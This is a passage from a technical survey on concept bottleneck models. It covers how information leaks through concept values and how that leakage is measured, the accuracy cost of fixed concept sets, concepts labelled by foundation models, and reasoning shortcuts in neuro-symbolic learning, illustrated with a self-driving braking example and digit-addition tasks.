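The engineer can repair the proof by treating z as one more input with a known range. If the design keeps z between −0.5 and 0.5, the lowest score at red = 1 is 0.5, and the guarantee holds for every image. The proof must then assume that red exceeds 0.875 instead of 0.75. Debot and colleagues use the same idea in their proof over every rule the selector could pick. The repair fails if z is unbounded or if its range is too wide to leave a useful guarantee.

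A model may need its side channel even when the concept set is complete. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. The two concepts determine the label, but no linear function of them computes it, so a model with a linear predictor has to use its side channel to get the label right.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn their definitions into scores between 0 and 1. For one concept, the task score is

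max(0, [I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y))

which gives 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, for the car with three options. The inter-concept score has the same form for each pair of concepts, with each term divided by the geometric mean of the two concepts' entropies. The model's scores are averages over its concepts.

One of their comparisons shows why accuracy cannot replace such scores. Two models trained on 3dshapes, a set of synthetic images, predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers supplied the true concept values, one model's label accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, but the other's fell to about 33 per cent because it had been using something other than the concepts. Both encoders would satisfy a contract that only required their rounded outputs to be correct.

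The leakage scores separated the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task score and this loss of accuracy under intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The inter-concept score correlated slightly less with it in most cases. The scores are useful for comparing designs, but a correlation of 0.49 leaves much of the variation in accuracy loss unexplained.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure a different quantity:

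I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

This measures how much the predicted concepts reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the true concepts. It is 0.5 bits for the car, the same as the difference I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y), but the two measures can disagree. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.99 for a near red light and 0.30 for every other image. It now misses distant red lights, and this poor concept prediction lowers I(Ĉ; Y) to 0.81 bits, below the true concept's 1 bit, so the task score is zero and doesn't show the leakage. The conditional measure remains 0.5 bits because, among images with a red light, the encoder's output still reveals the distance.

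The conditional measure, I(Y; Ĉ | C), can also miss leakage when the true concepts fully determine the label. Parisini and colleagues found that a predictor given CUB's species-level concept labels identifies every species correctly, so the measure is zero on that dataset whatever the soft values contain. A score computed for each concept separately can still show that a single soft value carries more information about the species than it should.

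Neither quantity can be computed exactly from a trained model. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their average losses. Each loss tends to overestimate the remaining uncertainty about the label, so their difference can be too high or too low. On synthetic data with controlled amounts of leakage, the estimates generally followed the correct trend. Some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and the results depended on the type of classifier.

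*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage without estimating information, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about an image or its class, so a model that predicts classes only through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, hard models scored 0.010, which is chance. A stochastic model, which represents dependencies between concepts with random logits, scored 0.050. A label-free model scored 0.653, about as high as with the correct labels. Its 892 concept values are real numbers computed from the features of a pretrained image network, and its linear predictor could predict the class from them whatever the concepts were called.

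Failing this test is strong evidence of leakage, but passing it is weaker evidence that there is none. An encoder trained on meaningless labels may output nearly the same value for every image, in which case it can leak little information. When the same design is trained on real labels, its output has to depend on the image, and its confidence may then vary with things other than the concept.

### A near-zero score for a model that bypasses its concepts

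Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. The concepts describe body parts, such as the shape of the head, and a known rule links them to the type. They computed Parisini and colleagues' scores for four designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model had a task score of 0.0523 and an inter-concept score of 0.0124. An energy-based model, which learns how well an image, its concepts and a label fit together, scored 0.0017 and 0.0000.

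The energy-based model has the best leakage scores of the four, although it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts until someone intervenes. The scores are accurate for the concept values, which contain almost no extra information about the label, but they don't measure whether those values determine the output.

So the definition of leakage covers only information that passes through the concepts. A separate condition has to cover information that goes around them:

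H(Ŷ | Ĉ) = 0

Here Ŷ is the model's own output, and we assume the model has no random steps. The condition holds when the concept values fully determine that output. This is true by construction in an ordinary bottleneck model but false in the energy-based model. For the ordinary model, an engineer can confirm the condition without data or estimates by checking which variables the label predictor receives.

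Skirzyński and colleagues exposed this reliance with an intervention that rounded a model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1. This added no information and left each concept's yes-or-no value unchanged. For concept sets from automatic pipelines, the energy-based model lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on the affected robots, because the intervention made it predict from the concepts instead of the image. Label-free bottleneck models lost 5 to 11 points. They have no separate path from the image, so their loss came from information in the exact concept values. The test detects both problems, but telling them apart requires knowing the model's design.

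Debot and Marra measure reliance on a side channel directly. They run the model once as usual and once with z replaced by values that do not depend on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images on which the two answers agree. The score is an average over test images, so a standard inequality bounds its error. With 1,000 independent test images, the margin is 4.3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The paper's example states a margin of 2 points, which would need about 4,600 images.

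At a score of 99 per cent, the side channel still changes the answer for one image in a hundred, and a proof over the concepts alone does not apply to those answers. The proof does apply if the engineer permanently switches off the side channel by fixing z and the proof uses that fixed value. Debot and Marra also penalise disagreement between the two modes during training, which makes the model rely less on z but does not remove the side channel.

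### Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual design never had a true bottleneck. Training rewards each concept value for predicting its concept, but nothing penalises it for containing more. In the extreme, one real number could encode the whole image and still predict the concept perfectly. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept it works as follows:

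1. The encoder computes a number for the concept, and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
2. The concept's true value sets a target: 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.
3. The penalty is half the squared distance between the encoder's number and the target. A weight γ sets its strength relative to the errors on the concepts and the label.

In the example with distant and near red lights, the soft values 0.80 and 0.99 correspond to logits of about 1.39 and 4.60. Both are about 1.6 from the target of 3, so each incurs a penalty of about 1.3. The penalty disappears only if both images produce exactly 3, and then the label predictor cannot tell them apart. The method reduces I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that the value Zⱼ still gives about the image X once we know the true concept Cⱼ. This includes information irrelevant to the label.

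To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors out of the concept set and trained classifiers to recover them from the model's internal values. The table gives label accuracy and the percentage of uncertainty about the omitted, label-related factors that these values removed beyond what the true concepts did. MPI3D and Shapes3D are image sets with known generating factors, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

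| Dataset | Omitted information, standard model | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Label accuracy, standard model | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

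On the two synthetic datasets, a strong penalty removed all the omitted information that the classifiers could detect, but accuracy fell sharply because the remaining concepts carry little information about the label. Factors unrelated to the label disappeared even under the weak penalty. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty lowered the measurement only from 18.5 to 17.6. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for datasets with highly varied images.

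A low leakage measurement can be misleading, as the weak penalty on Shapes3D shows. The classifiers recovered only 2.5 per cent of the uncertainty about the omitted factors, yet the model still identified every shape correctly, so information about the shape was clearly getting through. With the strong penalty, the model identified 30 per cent of shapes correctly. The measurement covered the colours of the floor and wall, but the values may have carried the shape directly.

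Mathematically, too, a small penalty does not prove that leakage is zero. The average penalty is an upper limit on the average extra information in the noisy values, so an average of 0.01 limits it to about 0.014 bits per concept. But the average can be small even when a few images have large penalties. If one image in a thousand has a penalty of 10 and the rest have none, the average is still 0.01. The limit also depends on the noise. If the running system leaves the noise out, a label predictor can in principle respond to the difference between 3.00 and 3.01. Finally, an average over the training images gives no guarantee for other images, such as a junction photographed in unfamiliar weather.

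Rounding gives a guarantee that does not depend on training. If the system rounds every concept value before the label predictor receives it, and there is no side channel, any two images with the same rounded concepts get the same output. This holds for any encoder weights, although the rounded values may still be wrong.

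## The accuracy cost of a fixed set of concepts

A bottleneck model that rounds its concepts and has no side channel can use only the information in the rounded values. If the designers left out something the task needs, the model loses accuracy, which is a common reason for allowing leakage.

### Incomplete concept sets

A concept set C is incomplete if the image X still tells us something about the label Y once we know every concept's true value:

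I(Y; X | C) > 0

This quantity equals H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C), so it measures only uncertainty that the image can remove. If the right action depends on whether a light is about to change, and no image shows that, omitting this concept does not reduce accuracy.

Take the car that brakes gently for a distant red light and hard for a near one, with "red light present" as its only concept. The two kinds of braking share the same concept value. The best accuracy for a model without leakage is

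Σ p(c) · max p(y | c)

where the sum runs over concept values c and the maximum over labels y. Half the images show no red light, and the model can get all of those right. The other half divide equally between distant and near lights, so it can get only half of them right. The total is 0.5 + 0.25, or 75 per cent. No leak-free model can do better, because its answers are unrelated to the label among images with the same true concepts. It does best by always giving the most common label. Adding the concept "the light is near" would raise the limit to 100 per cent.

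A fixed set of concepts can have a serious gap even when its accuracy limit is high. If nine in ten red lights were distant, the best possible accuracy would be 95 per cent, but the car would reach it by braking gently at every near red light.

### Measured losses

In 2020, Koh and colleagues found that predicting through a fixed set of concepts barely reduced accuracy. On the knee X-rays, their jointly trained bottleneck model had a typical error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. Radiologists use the model's ten concepts directly when they grade a knee. On the bird photographs, the ordinary network identified 82.5 per cent of species correctly, the joint model 80.1 per cent and the independently trained model 76.0 per cent. The near parity therefore depends partly on joint training, which lets the concept values change to suit the label.

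These experiments used 112 bird concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number and found that removing concepts lowered accuracy more in models that limit leakage than in models that don't. An independently trained model with 22 concepts, from seven of the 28 attribute groups, identified the species correctly 47.6 per cent of the time.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs on full and reduced concept sets. It also reports results for a linear predictor that receives the true concepts, which show roughly how well the concepts alone can predict the class. AwA2 has 50 animal classes.

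| Label accuracy, per cent | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear predictor given true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual model | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

With the full concept sets, the hard bottleneck roughly matches the ordinary network. With the reduced sets, it loses 17 points on CUB and 24 on AwA2, for partly different reasons. The nine AwA2 concepts are too few, since even a linear predictor given their true values scores 16 points below the ordinary network. The 22 CUB concepts could in principle support 84.9 per cent accuracy, well above the ordinary network, so the loss there comes from the encoder's mistakes. Each mistake probably lowers accuracy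 more when the set is small, because fewer other concepts remain to separate the same two species.

A larger set of concepts gives the encoder more chances to make an error, which matters when one error can change the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues had models judge images of completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If the encoder gets each concept wrong independently 1 per cent of the time, 24 per cent of boards have at least one error. An error rate of 3 per cent per concept raises that share to 56 per cent.

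Even so, the bottleneck helped greatly on this task. Each model could decline to judge a board, and aimed to be right on 99 per cent of those it did judge. At the higher image resolution, the bottleneck model judged 80 per cent of boards and an ordinary network judged 3 per cent. The 27 concepts are complete, and the bottleneck probably helped because learning each check separately is easier than learning the whole rule at once.

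### Complete on paper

The 112 bird concepts are complete only because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) instead trained classifiers on the labels that workers had originally given to individual photographs. The best classifier identified only 37.5 per cent of species.

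This limit is not strict, because a single worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and an image can show finer differences than a yes-or-no label records. But the workers' labels agree with the species labels on only about 82 per cent of image-concept pairs, so an encoder that matches the species labels 96 per cent of the time must be predicting some attributes from other signs of the species. When Saralajew and colleagues let each concept score depend on only a small patch of the image, 33 pixels across, a linear classifier's accuracy on the scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Much of bottleneck models' accuracy on CUB may therefore come from information other than the named attributes visible in the photograph.

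A concept set that is complete for the training images can also be incomplete in use. In Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark, a robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointy or flat. One concept set instead listed the six foot shapes in the training images. In the test images, 40 per cent of robots had one of four new shapes, so all six foot concepts were false for them. Even with every concept corrected, the bottleneck model classified only 77 per cent of these robots correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the others. A model with the general concept "pointy feet" classified 91 per cent of the robots with new foot shapes correctly and 93 per cent of the others. A list of known traffic-light designs could fail in the same way when a city installs a new design.

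### Concepts from foundation models

Annotating concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent systems get the concepts and their labels from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. A language model lists concepts for each class, and a vision-language model, which compares images with text, scores each image for each concept.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compares concept bottlenecks with a linear classifier on the same image features. On ImageNet100, a set of objects, the bottleneck scored 85.5 per cent and the linear classifier 91.3 per cent. On Places365, a set of scenes, the bottleneck scored 35.4 per cent and the linear classifier 47.3 per cent. The bottleneck scores include a gain of two to three points from training the bottlenecks to imitate the linear classifier's outputs. The gap depends heavily on the image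 network. With the strongest network tested, the best bottleneck scored 96.1 per cent on ImageNet100 and the linear classifier 96.6 per cent.

High accuracy does not show that such a model needs its concepts. Many recent designs compute concepts as weighted sums of image features, then compute class scores as weighted sums of concepts. Suppose the features are u and v, the two "concepts" are u + v and u − v, and the best class score is 3u + v. The label predictor can recover it exactly:

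2(u + v) + (u − v) = 3u + v

The names of the two concepts make no difference. Tapli and colleagues got more than 85 per cent accuracy on ImageNet100 with a linear model whose concepts were random strings of letters, and a similar result with terms from Roman law. When they added a non-linear step to the encoder, random concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy was still roughly 60 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing, so plenty of information passed through the concepts.

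The concept labels vary in quality. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from three models with reference annotations. The table lists precision (the share of a model's labels that agree with the reference) first and recall (the share of reference labels that the model recovers) second, both averaged over concepts.

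| Labelling model | Shapes3D | CelebA (faces) | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Debole and colleagues suggest that the simple synthetic images of Shapes3D gave the worst results because they look unlike the models' training data. They also note that larger models might label better but would need more computation. Poor concepts did not always lead to poor final labels. On Shapes3D, a label-free bottleneck model scored 0.96 out of 1 for its final labels and 0.31 for its concepts, while a model trained on the reference annotations scored 0.99 for both.

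Average accuracy can also hide errors on the concept that matters most. Skirzyński and colleagues compared two sources of corrections for the robot task, a language model and a simulated expert, each right about 80 per cent of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the improvement possible with perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11 per cent. Most of the language model's errors were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. For the braking car, a labelling model with 95 per cent average accuracy would be of little use if most of its errors were about red lights.

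### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. User studies suggest people value interpretability but put accuracy first. For a model to be accurate with an incomplete set, its label predictor must get the missing information from somewhere other than the true concepts.

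The paper therefore defines a benign form of leakage. It divides the representation of each concept into an aligned part C̄ᵢ, which a person changes when correcting the concept, and a residual part Rᵢ. Two conditions must hold approximately:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual parts together contain the label information that the concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means every concept except i. What a concept says about the label sits in the part that a person can change.

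In the car, a harmless design would store "red" as a yes-or-no value and the distance as a separate number, so a passenger could correct "red" without changing the distance. If the encoder instead stores the distance in the value of "red", as 0.80 or 0.99, correcting "red" erases the distance.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective: the label error after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. Suppose corrections leave the residual R untouched and the label predictor is flexible enough. The lowest value this error can reach is then

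H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so reducing the error means increasing the information about the label in R. This gives sufficiency, but the argument for localisation is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training favours simple solutions, and that using the corrected value directly is simpler than storing the same concept again elsewhere.

The main experiment used the 22 bird concepts and a model with 500 extra unnamed values. Correcting concepts improved the model's accuracy only when it was trained with the new term. With the term, it identified 73.3 per cent of species before any correction, compared with 47.6 per cent for the independently trained bottleneck, and predicted concepts about as well. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the strict model. The average was 4.5 between two strict models trained from different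 random starts, and 2.0 between the strict model and the model trained without the new term.

Other designs and datasets mostly showed the same pattern, with some limits. On AwA2 with nine concepts, models that leak extra information through their concept values became less accurate when people began correcting those values, because each correction overwrote useful information. On a scene dataset with about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75 per cent of the extra values at random during training to stop the model from memorising examples.

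### Correction and proof

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that claims about lost interpretability often can't be tested because the people making them don't define interpretability. For verification, it can be defined by whether a named variable keeps its role in a theorem. The variable does so if the stated property holds for every value of the label predictor's other inputs. The model with 500 extra values may pass all of Espinosa Zarlenga's tests and still fail this one.

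Suppose the earlier braking score, with its minimum of 1 at red = 1, also had 500 extra values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of −0.01. The largest weights would still belong to named concepts, but the extra values together could lower the score by 5 and, like the side channel z, reverse the decision to brake. The new training term does not rule this out, because it reduces the average error over training images without limiting the worst case, so corrections could raise accuracy across thousands of test images and still fail on one.

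People who correct a model as they use it want their corrections to improve its answers on average, and well-trained leakage helps with that. An engineer proving a contract wants the named variables to determine whether the property holds in every case, even if the model makes more mistakes as a result. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that when concepts are missing, a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions either. Its concept values don't account for everything that determines the true label, but they do account for the model's own output, which is what the proof needs.

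Leakage also raises concerns about how models handle unfamiliar images. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it can make corrections much less effective when conditions change and can help a model exploit accidental patterns, but treats such patterns as a problem of neural networks in general. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is benign, but want researchers to identify where extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

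The conflict is smaller when the property needs fewer concepts than the label does. For example, whether the car should brake depends only on "red", but how hard it should brake also depends on distance. An engineer could use a strict bottleneck to decide whether to brake and a leaky model to choose between gentle and hard braking. The proof that the car brakes for a reported red light would then hold regardless of the leaky model's output, and the combined system could still reach 100 per cent accuracy.

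### Larger concept sets

Adding the missing concepts reduces the accuracy loss without causing leakage, but each one adds a guarantee to the encoder's contract. If the label predictor is linear, each new concept adds only one multiplication per score to the proof. Justifying the new guarantee is harder, because someone has to define the concept and show that the encoder detects it.

Very large concept sets can also raise accuracy for the wrong reason. Published label-free systems use up to ten thousand concepts for the bird task. When Debole and colleagues restricted several of these systems to the 112 standard concepts, the systems scored below their published results, even though those 112 concepts determine the species. The team suspects that a long list preserves more information about the label even when its concepts mean little.

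*AnyBottle* keeps the set of concepts small by adding them only as needed. It starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns in a network's internal features, then repeatedly adds the one that best explains the remaining difference between the bottleneck and an ordinary classifier. It stays close to that classifier's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier annotation-free methods. A person or another model names the patterns only after they are selected, so a contract about "red light present" would depend on a name given to an existing pattern. With a few dozen concepts, people can at least check every name.

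*AnyBottle* can also stop reading concepts once it is confident, setting the rest to 0. A proof still applies if the range it covers for every concept includes 0. But a proof that assumes "red" is above 0.75 doesn't apply if the model stops before reading "red", even if the encoder has detected the light. To use that proof, the engineer would have to make the model read "red" every time.

### Concept embeddings

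A concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image for each concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and passes on a mixture:

p·v⁺(x) + (1 − p)·v⁻(x)

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept. A correction sets p to 1 or 0, but the remaining vector still depends on the image x, so it can still carry the missing information. Training usually includes random corrections, which have much the same effect as Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term.

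This recovers nearly all the lost accuracy in Marcou and colleagues' comparison, but it does not guarantee that the model can use the missing concept under new conditions. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot task, a classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar foot shapes recovered those shapes from the vectors with 99 per cent accuracy, while one trained only on familiar feet reached between 30 and 90 per cent. The vectors contained the information, but a predictor trained on the old shapes could not reliably use it.

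Concept embeddings make the contract larger and less informative. With 22 concepts, each represented by a vector of 16 numbers, the label predictor takes 352 inputs, while people see only 22 probabilities. Saralajew and colleagues found that a linear classifier given only the visible concept scores identified 69.7 per cent of bird species, compared with 76.9 per cent for the embedding model. To prove that the car brakes when p = 1 for "red", an engineer would have to cover every vector v⁺ that the encoder can produce for a red light, and the probability sets no limit on those vectors.

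Marcou and colleagues' residual model is a more manageable alternative. It adds 20 unnamed yes-or-no values to the concepts and learns how all their scores vary together, so that correcting a concept also updates related unnamed values. For example, if the score for "red" has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with an unnamed score, raising "red" from −2 to 3 raises the unnamed score's average by 2.5. With 22 bird concepts, correcting all of them raised accuracy above 90 per cent, compared with the 84.9 per cent achievable from the true concepts alone.

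Each of the 20 unnamed values is 0 or 1 and the label predictor is linear, so an engineer can treat these values like the bounded side channel z. The braking guarantee holds as long as their negative weights total less than 1 in absolute value, whatever the values mean.

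## Correct answers from wrongly learned concepts

Many neuro-symbolic systems are trained without concept labels. Instead of training a label predictor, engineers write rules that connect the concepts to the final answer, then train the concept encoder on images paired only with correct answers. The encoder may then learn concepts that do not match their names, even though the system obeys the rules and gives the right answers. This problem is called a reasoning shortcut, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews it.

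### Swapping two concepts

Suppose the car must brake exactly when there is a red light or a car in front. The encoder outputs a probability for each concept. In one common design, the system then adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations c that imply braking:

p(brake | x) = Σ p(c | x)

If the encoder gives 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "car in front", and treats them as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability of braking is therefore 0.92.

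Training raises the probability of the correct answer. For an image labelled "brake", raising the probability of either "car" or "red light" achieves this, and the label does not specify which of the two the image shows. So the encoder can learn to report every red light as a car and vice versa.

The table shows what this swap does under two rules. The second, adapted from an example by Marconato and colleagues, allows an ambulance to pass a red light in an emergency but still requires it to brake for a car in front.

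| On the road | Swapped report | Everyday rule, either encoder | Emergency rule, correct encoder | Emergency rule, swapped encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | accelerate | accelerate | accelerate |
| Red light only | Car only | brake | accelerate | brake |
| Car only | Red light only | brake | brake | accelerate |
| Both | Both | brake | brake | brake |

The swap changes no decision under the everyday rule, so more training images would not help, even if they covered all four situations and were all labeled correctly. Under the emergency rule, the swap makes the ambulance wait at red lights on a clear road and drive into the car ahead.

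The swap is one of 26 shortcuts. Only "neither" implies accelerating, so the encoder has to classify that situation correctly. It can classify each of the other three situations as any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities, only one of which is correct.

All 26 would disappear if the encoder had to judge the light from one part of the image and the car from another. An image with only a red light would then force it to report a red light, since the other part shows no reason to brake. But Marconato and colleagues note that finding those parts in road images takes hand-drawn boxes or an object detector, which can make its own mistakes.

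### A wrong way to read digits

Researchers often study shortcuts with handwritten digits. A network reads two images one at a time, and training uses only the sum of the two digits. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use a version called MNIST-Half, which contains only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums:

- 0 + 0 = 0
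- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

To find the shortcuts, treat each digit image as an unknown value between 0 and 4. The first sum forces images of 0 to have the value 0, and the second then forces images of 1 to have the value 1. Let a be the value the network gives to images of 2. Images of 3 must have the value 5 − a and images of 4 the value 6 − a. Since no value may exceed 4, a is 2, 3 or 4:

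| Value given to images of 2 | Images of 3 | Images of 4 | Third sum | Fourth sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

All three assignments give perfect answers in training. On a new pair showing 3 and 4, the correct answer is 7, but the second assignment gives 5 and the third gives 3.

### When the answers determine the concepts

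Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules, the concept combinations in the training data, the training objective and the functions the encoder can learn. If the encoder can learn any function of the whole image, shortcuts exist unless each answer follows from only one combination of concepts. The braking rule doesn't meet this condition because three combinations lead to "brake".

Restricting the encoder makes the condition easier to meet. If the same network reads each digit separately and the training data include every pair of digits, it has to read each 3 as 3 for a pair of 3s to sum to 6, and the same argument works for every other digit. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem for tasks like this, where k images are read together and repeating one value across all of them gives a different answer for each value. As the error rate on answers approaches zero, the error rate on concepts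 is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error rate. For pairs, the bound therefore still allows a concept error of around 10 per cent, up to a constant factor, when the answer error is 1 per cent.

*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) expresses the general question of whether a system can learn concepts from answers as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding values for variables that meet a list of conditions. The variables are groups of inputs that the encoder treats alike, the values are concepts, and each training example adds a condition. According to Marconato and colleagues, the paper proves that the system can learn the concepts exactly when this problem has one solution; for MNIST-Half, it has three.

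*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) examines a test for uniqueness in tasks where each value belongs to exactly one kind of image. The test swaps two values in a valid assignment and checks whether the result is also valid. If any swap produces another valid assignment, the concepts are ambiguous, but they can be ambiguous even if no swap does.

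Their counterexample has three kinds of image, which we can call A, B and C, with the intended values 0, 1 and 2. The rules are that B is one more than A and C is one more than B, where counting returns to 0 after 2. Three assignments obey both rules:

- A = 0, B = 1, C = 2
- A = 1, B = 2, C = 0
- A = 2, B = 0, C = 1

Swapping 0 and 1 in the first assignment gives A = 1, B = 0, C = 2, which breaks the first rule. Every other swap also breaks a rule, but two shortcuts remain because rotating all three values together satisfies every rule. The rules link all three images in a chain, so connecting every concept is not enough to prevent shortcuts either. Learning the true value of any one image would determine the other two.

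A reliable check, which an engineer can run before training any network, is to give the rules to a solver, exclude the intended assignment and ask for another. If none exists, the rules determine the concepts. Takemura and colleagues prove that the check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but their solver took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks. It found no one-to-one shortcuts in two of them, including MNIST-Half, where both wrong assignments use some value twice. On a driving task with 21 concepts, it reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. The team used only a few constructed examples for that task, so a full training set might leave fewer. Without the one-to-one requirement, their repair method had to fix 21 values, as many as there are concepts, to remove the shortcuts.

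### Labels and prototypes

Labelling some of the concepts may not be enough for a network to learn them all correctly. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested this on another version of digit addition with a restricted set of sums, labelling every training image of a 4 or a 9. They used three established systems. DeepProbLog adds up probabilities as in the braking formula, Semantic Loss penalises broken rules during training, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. The F1 score for the concepts, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.01 for DeepProbLog, 0.22 for Semantic Loss and 0.12 for Logic Tensor Networks. Adding a term that encourages the use of all the digits raised these scores to 0.96, 0.31 and 0.98.

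Their own method uses prototypes. The network turns each image into a point, and the prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the higher the probability of that concept. Both rules and labelled examples influence where the network places an unlabelled image.

With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised concept accuracy from 8–13 per cent to 95–98 per cent in the three systems. Part of this gain comes from the labels themselves. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead pretrained ordinary encoders on the labelled images and more than 150 altered copies, accuracy reached 51–64 per cent. On a task with coloured shapes, pretraining did almost as well as prototypes, raising DeepProbLog's F1 score from 0.25 to 0.91, compared with 0.94 for prototypes.

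Results on real driving images were much weaker. The researchers annotated 126 images with 21 concepts each, and DeepProbLog's F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The supporting theory assumes that images of each concept form their own cluster, which is plausible for digits but harder to achieve for the many things that might make a car stop. Prototypes also work best with an example of every concept. On the coloured shapes, omitting examples of one concept lowered DeepProbLog's score to 0.65, and omitting examples of two lowered it to 0.42.

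*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled example per concept. The method works out the permitted concept combinations in advance, so the amount of computation needed to evaluate its training objective does not grow with the number of logical operations in the rules.

### Several tasks with the same concepts

A second task can rule out shortcuts that fit the first, as the emergency rule does for the swapped encoder. This requires correct answers for both tasks, and the tasks must distinguish between the concepts that the system could confuse.

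Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training pairs, (4, 5) and (3, 2). Many assignments of digits fit the sums alone, 9 and 5. They state that adding the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct assignment. However, a sum and a product don't determine the order of two numbers, so a network that swaps 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, still gets every sum and product right. A third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger than the second, rules out these swaps. Without multiplication, addition and comparison would still allow other shortcuts, such as reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6.

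Even when the answers allow only one assignment, training may not find it. In MNIST-Half, adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 forces a to be 2 and removes both shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue measured how accurately several systems read the digits after training on the original four sums, on these five, and on seven that also included 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. The systems included NeurASP, which combines a network with a logic solver, and their own method, MatLP, which encodes the rules as matrices.

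| Digit accuracy, per cent | Four sums | Five sums | Seven sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, general addition rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| MatLP | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
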